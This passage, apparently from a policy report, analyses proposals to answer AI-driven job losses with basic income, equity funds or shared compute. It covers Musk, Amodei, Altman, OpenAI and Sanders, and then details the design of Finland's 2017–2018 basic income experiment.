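Musk's growth forecast is also extreme. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when users on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. A thousandfold increase by 2036 would require output to double every year. Amodei, who also expects AI to transform the economy, has suggested that growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, which would multiply output by 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years. Musk's argument could still work at that rate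 if the money supply grew more slowly than output. A state that paid for the cheques with taxes would not need to create any money.

A bigger problem is that some prices can rise even as the average falls. Robots may be able to provide more cars, meals and medical care, but they cannot create more land in the middle of a city. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes Pratyush Rai, head of the software company Merlin AI, as writing that if everyone gets a large cheque, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle."

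Suppose the people of a town buy 800 units of goods a year at a price of 1 and rent 20 plots of land at 10 each, spending 1,000 in total. Robots then raise the supply of goods tenfold, to 8,000 units, and government cheques double the town's spending to 2,000, while the number of plots stays at 20.

| | Before | After, with a fifth of spending on land | After, with half of spending on land |
|---|---|---|---|
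| Price of a unit of goods | 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Rent for a plot | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of everything the town used to buy | 1,000 | 560 | 1,100 |

If people keep spending a fifth of their money on land, the total cost of what they used to buy falls by 44%. Musk is then right about average prices, but rents have doubled and the town has no more land than before. People who already have all the goods they want may spend a larger share on land. If they spend half their money on it, rents rise fivefold and average prices rise by 10%.

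The town as a whole is still richer, because its income has doubled and goods are plentiful, but a particular family may not be. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, a family's share of the land equals its share of total income. A family that lives on a cheque worth half the average income can therefore rent only half the average plot, however cheap food becomes. How much a family can get of things like land depends on how large its cheque is compared with other people's incomes.

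Many of those other people would own robots. The monthly cheques would end up with the firms that sell the goods, and unless the state taxed the money back, the owners could use it to outbid everyone else for land. Lower costs may also take time to reach customers. *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (席, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the example of a firm that replaces nine of its ten workers. The savings might lower prices, but more often they go first into profits and the share price.

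Musk's answer to the scarcity of land is that everyone who wants a penthouse can have one. He is partly right, because robots could put up taller buildings, and faster transport would bring more land within reach of a city centre, if planning laws allowed it. But only a limited number of flats can overlook Central Park. Energy may also stay scarce for a while. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, Musk says that outside China, electricity and cooling limit AI more than chips do.

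Musk also predicts in that interview that money will not matter in 2036, because machines will supply more than anyone could consume. If so, nobody will need cash payments by then. He concedes that people will need money "between now and then", but output would still be limited until then, and large payments could push up prices.

The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, objects that AI will create new jobs and that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". Nobody can check the second claim without knowing the size of the payment. A government that borrows in its own currency, as the United States does, is also less likely to default outright, but falling prices would increase the real burden of its existing debts.

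### Amodei's order of measures

Amodei has written about lost jobs in three long essays since 2024, and his proposals have become more specific. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, he expected people to remain employable for some time. As long as AI does only 90% of a job, he argued, people become much more productive at the other 10%. In the long run he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that this would no longer hold. A large universal basic income might then be the answer, but he suspected that it would "only be a small part of a solution". He did not say how large it should be or who should pay. In an interview with Axios in May 2025 he did suggest a source of money, a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process.)

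In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explains why AI might do more lasting damage than earlier waves of automation. About 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, and when machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and later into offices. AI could be different because it may also be good at the new jobs, and because it could affect many similar occupations at once. A graduate who can't find work in finance can usually try consulting or law, but AI may reduce entry-level hiring in all three.

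Many economists would answer with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it is worth leaving people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei thinks this no longer holds when the gap becomes very wide. Suppose a person can check 10 forms an hour, and an AI that costs $1 an hour can check 10,000. An hour of the person's work then saves a tenth of a cent of AI time. An employer would pay no more than that for it, and sending over the forms would cost more. The person could still earn a living at tasks that AI does badly, or where customers want a human, but Amodei doubts there will be enough of these for nearly everyone.

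Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Stanford researchers found an employment shortfall among young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, which fits the direction of his prediction but is far smaller than half. The period he gave runs until 2030.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* does not mention a basic income among its remedies for lost jobs. He wants better data, and wants companies to use AI to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. He suggests that rich companies might keep paying employees long after their work stops being worth their wages. He also calls for progressive taxes, either on everyone or on AI companies in particular.

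Amodei raises basic income again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), but only as a late step. He would first track job losses more closely, then use incentives to keep people employed, such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance. If demand for labour still fell sharply and permanently, many people would need long-term income support. The mechanisms he names for this include a UBI and accounts that give everyone some capital.

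His wage insurance would pay people the whole difference between their old and new salaries. This protects them well, but someone who used to earn $5,000 a month would end up with $5,000 whether the new job paid $3,000 or $4,000, and would have no financial reason to choose the better-paid one. Insurance that covers only half the difference avoids this problem, but people still lose some income.

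Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's own framework, links similar measures to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, it proposes wage insurance, training grants, incentives to retain workers, and wider access to capital accounts.
- At 10%, it gives priority to larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the worst-hit sectors and for basic needs.
- At an unprecedented level, it proposes long-term replacement of lost incomes, which "might include basic income", along with state investment funds and ways to share company ownership.

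American unemployment is still below the level in even the mildest of these scenarios. A literally unprecedented rate would have to exceed the 24.9% of 1933. The rate can also miss much of the damage, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed and others may keep their jobs at lower pay. Anthropic wants governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share of national income as well, but the summary sets no thresholds for them.

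Amodei's sequence suits the mild version of the automation argument, in which most people keep working and the state has time to see which measures help. It is riskier if jobs disappear quickly. Amodei thinks the first policy responses are at least a year behind AI's progress. If unemployment rose from 10% to 25% within a year, lawmakers would need to have already designed the payment and the taxes to fund it.

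### Other supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in May 2024 that he had advised people in Downing Street that a universal basic income was a good idea. He expected AI to create wealth that would go to the rich and not to the people who lost their jobs. This argument is about how wealth is distributed, so it can hold even if total employment recovers. He did not specify the size of the payment in the interview.

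Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, similarly argued in his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* that a UBI could become crucial as AI reduces the need for human labour, and that governments should ensure the wealth is shared fairly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was less definite. He told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that he expected "radical abundance" but regarded its fair distribution as more of a political question, and his remarks don't imply any particular payment.

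The best-known opponent is probably the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that a UBI would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and that people are meant to be useful and productive. He also rejects the premise that AI will reduce the need for human work, because he believes technology increases that need by widening what people can do.

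Andreessen's claim about work would be false if technology permanently left many people unable to earn a living. Cash trials can partly test his other objection, that recipients become passive. But his picture of farmed animals is also about dependence on the state, and a three-year, privately funded trial cannot show much about that. David Sacks, another investor, dismissed universal basic income in June 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI. He called a future in which people stop working and live on government benefits a fantasy of the left.

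### What governments have said

In Britain, Jason Stockwood, the investment minister and a longtime technology investor, raised the idea in early 2026. He told the *Financial Times* that the country would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", and mentioned "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong learning to help people retrain. Fortune (2026) describes the government as weighing a UBI for workers in areas with high exposure to AI. Stockwood's own remarks were more tentative, and he did not announce a policy or suggest an amount. A payment limited to workers in certain industries would not be universal. It would be closer to Trade Adjustment Assistance, and officials would again have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to AI.

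The Trump administration has discussed cash payments to the public, though not a basic income. In February 2025 Trump said he was considering giving the public a fifth of the savings from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting programme that Musk then led. According to Barrington, the proposal in circulation would have given households that pay tax up to $5,000, but only if DOGE saved $2 trillion. It never became law, and it would have been a single payment that excluded the poorest.

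Neither the White House nor lawmakers took up Musk's April 2026 call for federal cheques, according to Particle.news' *Musk Calls for 'Universal High Income' Checks to Offset AI Job Losses*. In June, Trump said he would meet executives of AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich" (Fortune, 2026). His words could describe a dividend, a tax, a gift of shares or free services, so they are not yet support for a UBI.

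### Whose interests the payments serve

The technology leaders who make these proposals would profit from the automation they want to compensate people for. Elon Musk's companies are examples, since Tesla is building humanoid robots and SpaceX is developing AI to do office work. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Semafor calls a universal high income the least he can do, given how much the robots will earn him.

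Talk of a UBI could help an AI company in several ways. People who are promised a cheque may be less inclined to resist layoffs or to demand that governments slow the technology down. Predictions of mass unemployment also signal to investors that the product can do the work of millions. And a cash payment doesn't change who owns the machines.

A financial interest in AI doesn't show that an advocate's case for a UBI is wrong, and it doesn't reliably predict who supports one. Andreessen has a large financial stake in AI and opposes a UBI. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, supports it, and so does Varoufakis, whose reasons have little to do with the fortunes of AI companies.

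Motive matters more when a claim has to be taken on trust. Outsiders can work out for themselves what happens to land prices when everyone has more money, but they cannot check Musk's forecast of what machines will produce in 2036. His companies' valuations also depend partly on investors believing that forecast. Readers can reasonably discount such forecasts and look for support from people who gain nothing from them.

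The proposed funding also shows whether the speaker would have to pay. Amodei proposes taxes on companies like his own and on capital gains, which would cost him and Anthropic's other owners money. He is open about the self-interest involved, warning billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But he names no rate, and the taxes for a basic income would come only after a permanent fall in demand for labour. For now, Anthropic has committed $350 million, about a dollar per American, to policy research and a fellowship programme.

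Musk's position is harder to interpret. Cheques paid for with newly created money would cost the owners of robots very little, and recipients would spend the money on what those owners sell. He told *The Economist* that he is fine with paying "trillions in tax", but he said so while predicting that money would be irrelevant within ten years.

Even sincere leaders could not guarantee the payments for long. Amodei worries that democracy works partly because the economy needs most of the population. If machines did nearly all the work, people could no longer pressure a government or a company by striking, and a later government could cut their payments with less to fear. A constitutional right to the payments might help. Giving people a share of the AI companies or their computing power, as Altman now proposes, might also help, because the state would find it harder to take away something people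 already own.

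## Shares of AI wealth or computing power instead of a fixed payment

A fixed payment leaves the ownership of AI unchanged. An alternative is to give everyone part of what AI produces, so that people's incomes grow with its output. Sam Altman or OpenAI has proposed doing this through yearly grants of company shares, a share of computing power, and a fund that invests on the public's behalf.

### The American Equity Fund

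In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman outlined an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value, in dollars. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18. A company with 975 million shares could issue 25 million new ones to the fund without spending cash, but its existing shareholders would then own a slightly smaller part of the company.

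Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them offshore, and because people who own shares want companies to do well. But he thought it would also give companies a reason to hand money to their shareholders instead of investing it in growth.

Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double, and subtracted 15% because the tax would make them less attractive to own. That leaves $136 trillion, and a 2.5% tax on it would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. Without the doubling, each adult would get $6,800. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%, so people who lost their jobs early would get much less.

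The estimate is a little above the $12,000 benchmark for a full UBI. But only about $5,100 of it would be paid in cash, from the land tax. The other $8,500 would be shares, and someone with no other income would have to sell most of them immediately. Altman expected technology to make goods cheaper, so the money would buy more. That may not help much with housing, since his own calculations assume that land doubles in price.

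Altman wanted people to use the money as they liked, so they could apparently sell shares they had received, but he would forbid them to sell, pledge or borrow against future distributions. Someone who sold every share immediately would miss later growth but still get a new distribution the next year. Someone who could afford to keep $8,500 of shares a year, earning 7% a year, would have about $117,000 after ten years.

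Most of the people who kept their shares would presumably have other income. The original shareholders' part of each company would shrink to 78% after ten years and to just under half after 28 years if nobody sold. If everybody sold, wealthier buyers would own the shares again, and the fund would work much like a UBI funded by a wealth tax.

### Universal basic compute

Altman suggested universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast in 2024. "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute," he said, referring to a future OpenAI model, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He thought this might be worth more than money because "you own like part of the productivity". TechSpot reported that he still saw benefits in a UBI but thought compute could replace it.

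A person would hold a claim on time in a data centre, and its resale value would depend on what others would pay for that time. The legal definition of the claim matters a great deal because AI is getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

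Suppose a monthly allotment lets an AI review 1,000 contracts, and each review sells for $1. If the law promises 1,000 reviews, the allotment loses 92% of its resale value in the first year. If the law promises a fixed amount of time on the chips, the loss depends on why reviews get cheaper. Better software lets the same chip do more reviews, which makes up for the lower price of each one, but cheaper chips lower the resale price of an hour on them. The table assumes that the rental price of a chip falls by 30% a year. The last row also assumes that the total number of chips doubles every year.

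| What the law promises each month | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contract reviews | $1,000 | $77 | $5.92 | $0.46 |
| A fixed amount of chip time | $1,000 | $700 | $490 | $343 |
| A fixed share of all chips | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,960 | $2,744 |

The fall in cost helps people who want to use AI but hurts those who need to sell their allotment to pay the rent. In the second row, the holder could get about 750,000 contract reviews a month after three years, far more than anyone needs, but would have only $343 to spend on everything else. Chip time also cannot be saved, so an hour left idle in June is not available in December.

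A share of all chips holds its value best, and Altman may mean something like this by "slice". But a share that grows automatically takes part of every new data centre from whoever built it, so it is a tax on companies, collected in computing time. In his remarks, Altman doesn't say who would bear this tax, or whether people could sell only this month's allotment or the right to all future ones. If they could sell all future allotments, someone behind on the rent might do so for a few thousand dollars and have nothing left when the next bill came.

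Most people without a job would probably resell nearly all of their compute, mainly to companies. They would then live on cash anyway, in an amount that changed with the price of chip time.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of assets whose returns can go to citizens. It would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, quotes the fund's aim of giving every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets".

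Citizens would have a claim to part of the fund's returns but hold no shares in their own names, so they would apparently have nothing to sell. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill the fund, and gives no size, formula or rules for running it. According to The Decoder, it also treats access to AI as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. That is the closest it comes to universal basic compute, but a right to use AI doesn't give anyone an income.

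A more definite proposal followed in July, when Altman reportedly floated the idea that each leading AI company should give 5% of its equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At a valuation of $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.5 billion. The Fulcrum puts the total at around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta did the same.

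The payments would be small. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each of 250 million adults would get $128, about a tenth of Alaska's dividend for 2026. Even if it paid only the 15 million workers whom Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace, each would get about $2,100 a year. If the companies gave away all of their shares instead of 5%, each adult would get only $2,560 a year. Prospect makes a similar point by comparing such a fund with American wages, which came to almost $12 trillion in 2024.

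Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a larger fund. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes his bill, under which the government would take half of the leading AI companies and pay citizens a 5% dividend every year. The paper values four of these companies at $7.7 trillion in total, and a 5% dividend on half of that would be about $770 per adult. According to Fortune, Sanders puts the figure at $1,000 a year, which is still a twelfth of the benchmark for a full UBI.

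These sums use today's share prices. If AI did most of the work, the companies that own it could be worth many times more, and the fund would grow with them. A payment of $12,000 per adult would need a fund of $75 trillion, so the 5% stakes would have to become about 94 times as valuable. Such a fund could replace lost wages only if the strong version of the argument from automation were right and the profits went to the companies in the fund.

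### Why Altman changed his mind

Three weeks after the policy paper came out, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026) is dated 29 April. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* gives the date as 30 April and cites a Business Insider article of 6 May, which helps explain why some reports place the interview in May.

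Altman still thought a fixed payment could be useful and said it "in some ways is a good idea". But he said it "does not get at what we're really going to need" once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital. He wanted people to share in the gains through collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him.

He doesn't mention any trial results in these remarks, and the timing suggests that they were not the main cause of his shift. He proposed shares in 2021 and compute in 2024, before OpenResearch published the employment results of the trial that grew out of his 2016 offer. TechSpot reported at the time that he expected the results to be positive. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that he had moved from basic income to shared wealth by July 2025. Disappointing findings may still have reduced his enthusiasm for basic income, but his stated reason concerns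 who owns the capital, which the trial did not test.

A cash payment tied to national income would also meet part of his case for ownership. Suppose national income is $90,000 per person and a UBI pays $12,000, or 13% of it. If AI doubles national income, the payment falls to under 7% unless lawmakers raise it. If they instead set the payment at 13% of national income per person, it would double too, without anyone owning a share.

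Shares have a further advantage if AI moves income from workers to owners. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. If income doubles to 200 while workers' share falls to 30%, owners get 140. A payment linked to national income would double, but one linked to profits would be three and a half times as large. This is the best reason to prefer ownership, but it holds only if workers' share of income falls. If competition between AI companies kept their profits low, most of the gains would go to their customers.

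### A year when share prices fall

Tying the income to profits also makes it less reliable. The table shows what an adult would get if share prices fell by 40% and land prices by 10%. It uses Altman's ten-year estimate for the American Equity Fund and the $800 billion of donated shares for the public wealth fund.

| | Ordinary year | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | $12,000 | $12,000 |
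| American Equity Fund | $13,600 | $9,690 |
| Public wealth fund that pays 4% of its value | $128 | $77 |
| Public wealth fund that pays out only its gains | Depends on the gains | $0 |

The American Equity Fund keeps paying because its income comes from the value of companies and land, which is still large after a crash. But $5,100 of the $9,690 would be shares, which a person without savings would have to sell while prices were low. (A fixed payment has its own risk, since tax revenue also falls in a recession and the government would have to borrow or cut something else.)

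A public wealth fund can make its payments fall more slowly by basing them on an average of several years. With a five-year average, the $128 would fall only to about $118 in the first bad year, but payments would keep falling if prices stayed low. Fortune (2026) notes that AI companies are "high-growth and cash-hungry". Such companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay citizens anything, and in a crash it would have to sell more shares to raise the same sum.

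Whether this risk hurts people depends on why prices fall. If AI replaces workers and makes its owners rich, the fund pays most when people need it most, an advantage over a fixed sum. If investors have overestimated AI, share prices could collapse and damage the wider economy. If companies also wait for downturns to lay people off, people could lose their jobs in the year the fund pays least.

Diversification reduces this risk. The American Equity Fund would hold every large company, and the fund proposed in OpenAI's paper would include firms that use AI but don't develop it. A fund of 5% stakes in a few AI developers and their suppliers would be much riskier. Personal accounts holding technology stocks, which *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes for adults, would also be much riskier.

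Personal accounts also bring back the problem of early sales. If the state divided the $800 billion among all adults once, each would get $3,200. If someone sold all their shares during a month without work and the price later rose tenfold, the buyer would get the $28,800 gain. The state could forbid sales, but then owners couldn't use the money in an emergency. They would have only a right to a yearly payment, which is close to a UBI with a variable amount.

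### Who could cut people off

Joanna Bryson, who teaches the politics of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, objects to basic income because she thinks it would reduce people's power. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) argues that paid work makes people more secure because somebody depends on them. People who live on a transfer outside the economy, she says, become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants", and whoever pays them can "just cut off the spigot". She would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions. *Congress should create a public AI wealth fund* also warns that cash transfers would weaken workers' bargaining power and create new dependencies, and recommends a fund instead.

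While employers still need people, an unconditional payment could instead give workers more leverage. Someone with an extra $1,000 a month can stay on strike longer or turn down a bad job. If machines do nearly everything, people lose the leverage that Amodei worries about whether or not the state pays them, and refusing the payment would not bring it back. Nor would a higher minimum wage help, because it does nothing for people no employer wants to hire and makes machines look cheaper by comparison. Bryson's remedy therefore suits a labour market much like today's, although her warning is most serious if work becomes scarce.

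Ownership only partly addresses the warning. It mostly moves the power to whoever runs the scheme, which for universal basic compute would be the company that operates the data centre. That company could slow the service, change the terms or suspend an account, and the holder would have no chips to take elsewhere. Weeks argues that private schemes like this risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations.

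The American Equity Fund would give people more protection, because a government would have to confiscate shares from millions of personal accounts to take back past payments. But the government could stop the next distribution by repealing the tax. Altman suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the range of the tax, mainly to stop people from voting themselves ever more money. If the amendment set a minimum as well as a maximum, it would also make the payments harder to cut. Each person would have very little say in how companies behave, because a few thousand dollars of shares spread over many companies carries almost no votes.

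A public wealth fund risks making the state think like a shareholder. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership confuses company profits with the public interest. If Nvidia's growth from $5 trillion to $10 trillion doubled part of the fund, the fund's managers would have every reason to support chip sales, and the government would have a reason to loosen regulation and tolerate the mistreatment of workers. It cites Norway's stakes in oil companies as a precedent. Salvaggio also objects that the fund would tie social programmes to the success of the AI industry, and Prospect suggests that the fund may be best understood as a way for AI companies to fend off regulation.

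Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. A government that held half the votes, as it might under Sanders's bill, could tell a company to keep its staff or share its technology. But it would also be regulating companies whose profits paid for its voters' dividends. A 5% stake creates less of a conflict of interest, but gives the public little control and very little money.

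Good rules can limit what politicians do with a fund. The Hoover Institution describes a Canadian fund whose board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. Its assets are legally separate from the government's, and changing its governing law takes broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, is reputed to be the best-governed in the world, yet the country's parliament still argues over which companies it should exclude. These safeguards make it harder for a government to raid the fund, but they leave ordinary citizens without a direct say in it. They also hold only as long as politicians and courts respect them. People who can no longer strike would have to rely mainly on their votes to ensure that.

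## How the Finnish basic income experiment was designed

Finland's government prepared to test a basic income because it suspected that benefit rules were keeping unemployed people out of jobs that already existed. Technology leaders were beginning to propose payments around the same time, but for a future with too few jobs.

### Why Finland ran it

In 2015 Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's new centre-right coalition promised a basic income experiment in a single line of its programme. The Finnish Government's bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi perustulokokeilusta* (2016), describes two obstacles to taking a job. One is financial, because tax and lost benefits can take most of a low wage. Olli Kangas, who led the planning, gives an extreme case in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment* of a single parent of two whose wage rose from 1,000 to 2,000 euros a month. Under the 2016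 rules, the parent kept 13 euros of the increase.

The other obstacle is paperwork, because recipients have to report what they earn, and their payments can arrive late or stop while officials work out the new amount. The government thought the fear of an interruption could put people off taking a short job, even if their payments were never interrupted.

The official aims also included adapting social security to "changes in the nature of work", according to *From Idea to Experiments* (2016) by Kela, the Social Insurance Institution that pays many of Finland's benefits. That is about as close as the plan came to automation. *The Rise (and Fall) of the Basic Income Experiment in Finland* (De Wispelaere, Halmetoja and Pulkka, 2018) cites a study of Finnish political documents on basic income, which found that 49% presented it as a way to make people more active and only 18% argued for it because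 work was changing. The trial was therefore meant to test whether unemployed people would work more if work paid better, and it ran while employment was rising.

### How the plan shrank

In autumn 2015 the government hired a group of researchers, led by Kela, to design the trial. *From idea to experiment* (Kangas, 2016) describes the design they wanted. They would draw participants from low-income adults aged 25 to 63, including people with jobs. Some participants would get 550 euros a month and others 600 or 700, with different tax rates. Comparing groups that received the same payment but faced different tax rates could have separated the substitution effect from the income effect. The researchers also hoped to enrol a large share of residents in a few towns, which might have shown how the payments affected neighbours and local employers.

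Little of this made it into the experiment. The researchers' final model was due on 15 November 2016 and payments were to start on 1 January 2017, which left about six weeks to pass a law and build a payment system. Kangas calls the timetable "completely unrealistic". The Tax Administration was replacing its computer systems and would have had to update more than ten old ones to apply a new tax rate. It advised waiting until 2019, then withdrew from the planning, and the Ministry of Finance refused to pay for extra help. The government would not postpone the start, and De Wispelaere and colleagues think it had the 2019 election in mind.

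Because the tax authority did not take part, the researchers could not test new tax rates. They also settled for a single payment level, partly because the constitution requires equal treatment unless there is a good reason not to.

Workers were dropped from the plan because the budget was only 20 million euros, which also had to cover administration. Kangas estimated that each participant with a job would cost about 14,000 euros over two years, so the whole budget would have paid for only about 1,400. Unemployed people would cost much less because Kela was already paying them roughly the same amount in benefits. It could keep using its ordinary benefit budget while they were out of work and draw on the 20 million only when they found a job. In May 2016 the minister of social affairs suggested starting with this group.

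The planners had hoped for as many as 10,000 participants but got 2,000, which made small effects hard to detect. Hämäläinen, Kanninen and Verho (2017), in *Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, estimated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an 11% increase in days worked.

The bill described the trial as a pilot for a broader experiment that would begin in 2018. Kela's *Final report for the Finnish basic income experiment recommends that the experiment* (2017) called for preparations to begin immediately, and for the broader experiment to include other low-income people and a matching tax model. The government refused to expand or extend the trial. Even some supporters of basic income were unhappy with the trial that remained, which a Left Alliance member of parliament called a partial basic income "in the same sense as a fork is a partial meal".

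### The draw and the payment

People were eligible if they were aged 25 to 58 on 1 December 2016 and had received one of Kela's two minimum unemployment benefits in November 2016. These benefits go to people who do not belong to an unemployment fund, have not worked enough recently, or have used up the higher benefit linked to their old wage. The law excluded some groups, such as pensioners and people on temporary layoff, which left 175,222 eligible people.

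On 15 December 2016 Kela drew 2,000 eligible people at random, and the other 173,222 became the control group. Kela wrote to the 2,000 on 28 December and first paid them on 9 January 2017. It did not tell the control group about the experiment, but Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the experiment* that members who followed the news could have worked out that they were in it.

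The government made participation compulsory because volunteers might include many people who already had a job lined up, and the basic income would then get the credit for work they would have done anyway. This would seriously distort a comparison between volunteers and everybody else. Researchers could avoid the problem by drawing lots among the volunteers, but the result would then apply only to the kind of people who volunteer. Because participation was compulsory, the Finnish result applied to everyone eligible. Official registers record everyone's employment, so the study lost no participants when measuring employment, its main outcome.

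Because participation was compulsory, the basic income had to match the benefit it replaced. The government thought it would be constitutionally problematic to force people onto a lower income. Parliament set the payment at 560 euros a month, tax-free, which was roughly what the 2017 minimum benefit of 697 euros came to after tax.

The rules are in the Finnish Parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 243/2016 vp* (2016), the text of the act. Kela paid the 560 euros every month, and recipients did not have to apply for it or look for work. If they found a job, they kept the whole payment and paid the same income tax on their wages as anyone else.

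Kela subtracted the 560-euro monthly basic income from any unemployment or sickness benefit for the same period. Someone whose benefits had come to 960 euros a month therefore got the basic income plus 400 euros of ordinary benefits. Recipients could still claim housing benefit and social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who cannot cover their basic expenses, but the usual means tests applied.

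Recipients lost the basic income if they took a pension or a student grant, went to prison, did military service or stayed abroad for more than 30 days. By the end of the experiment, 94 of the 2,000 had stopped receiving it.

### What a job was worth

For people who stayed out of work, income hardly changed, except that in January 2017 nearly all of them received both the basic income and the unemployment benefit still owed for December. The basic income made a difference when they found a job. The table is based on the average participation tax rates that Verho and colleagues report. "Kept" is how much better off a person would be with the job than without it.

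| Monthly wage | Lost on ordinary benefits | Kept | Lost on basic income | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 53.1% | €469 | 41.3% | €587 |
| €2,000 | 65.5% | €690 | 42.5% | €1,150 |

For a job paying 2,000 euros a month, the basic income raised the monthly gain from working by 460 euros, but for one paying 1,000 euros it added only 118, because the ordinary benefit shrinks gradually as earnings rise. The first 300 euros of earnings don't reduce the benefit, and each further euro reduces it by 50 cents, so a person who earns 1,000 euros still gets about half of it. It runs out at a wage of about 1,700 euros for someone without children, and a recipient of the basic income gains the full 560 euros only from that wage up.

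The trial therefore helped people who could get a full-time job most, although the government had been especially worried about part-time and short-term work. People in short jobs still benefited from the simpler paperwork. A wage of 2,000 euros is low for full-time work in Finland, where the median is about 3,200, but many participants may have been unable to earn it. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter had a native language other than Finland's official ones, and on average they had worked 24 days in 2016.

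The trial also left other benefit traps in place. People who received both housing benefit and social assistance would have lost 81.4% of a 2,000-euro wage under the ordinary rules. With the basic income they still lost 61.4%, because those two benefits shrank as their earnings rose.

### Why parents kept claiming ordinary benefits

The ordinary unemployment benefit is higher for parents. In 2017 the supplement was 5.28 euros a day for one child and up to 10 euros for three or more, which made the benefit 16% to 31% larger. The basic income was 560 euros a month for everybody, so unemployed parents would have lost money if it had replaced their benefit. Kela let them claim the difference, but to get it they had to register as jobseekers and follow the usual rules.

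According to Kangas, about 40% of the treatment group had unemployment benefits with such conditions. A parent who ignored the rules would lose the extra money but keep the 560 euros. Still, these people had a financial reason to behave much like the control group, so the trial was a weaker test of what happens when the state stops requiring people to look for work.

People without children also had a reason to stay in contact with the employment office. Participants in its training and work programmes could receive 9 euros a day for expenses and a supplement of 4.74 euros on top of their benefits. Kela did not tell the office who was on the basic income, so the office presumably offered both groups the same services.

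### The reform of January 2018

Halfway through the experiment, the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits. Under its "active model", unemployed people had to work at least 18 hours or spend five days in an employment programme every three months. If they did neither, they lost 4.65% of their benefit for the next three months. De Wispelaere and colleagues write that the government seemed to see no contradiction between these conditions and an unconditional basic income, because it regarded both as ways to get people into work.

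The new rule put much more pressure on the control group, where someone on the full minimum benefit could lose about 32 euros a month. A parent on the basic income could lose only a few euros of the extra benefit, and a recipient who claimed no unemployment benefit could not lose anything.

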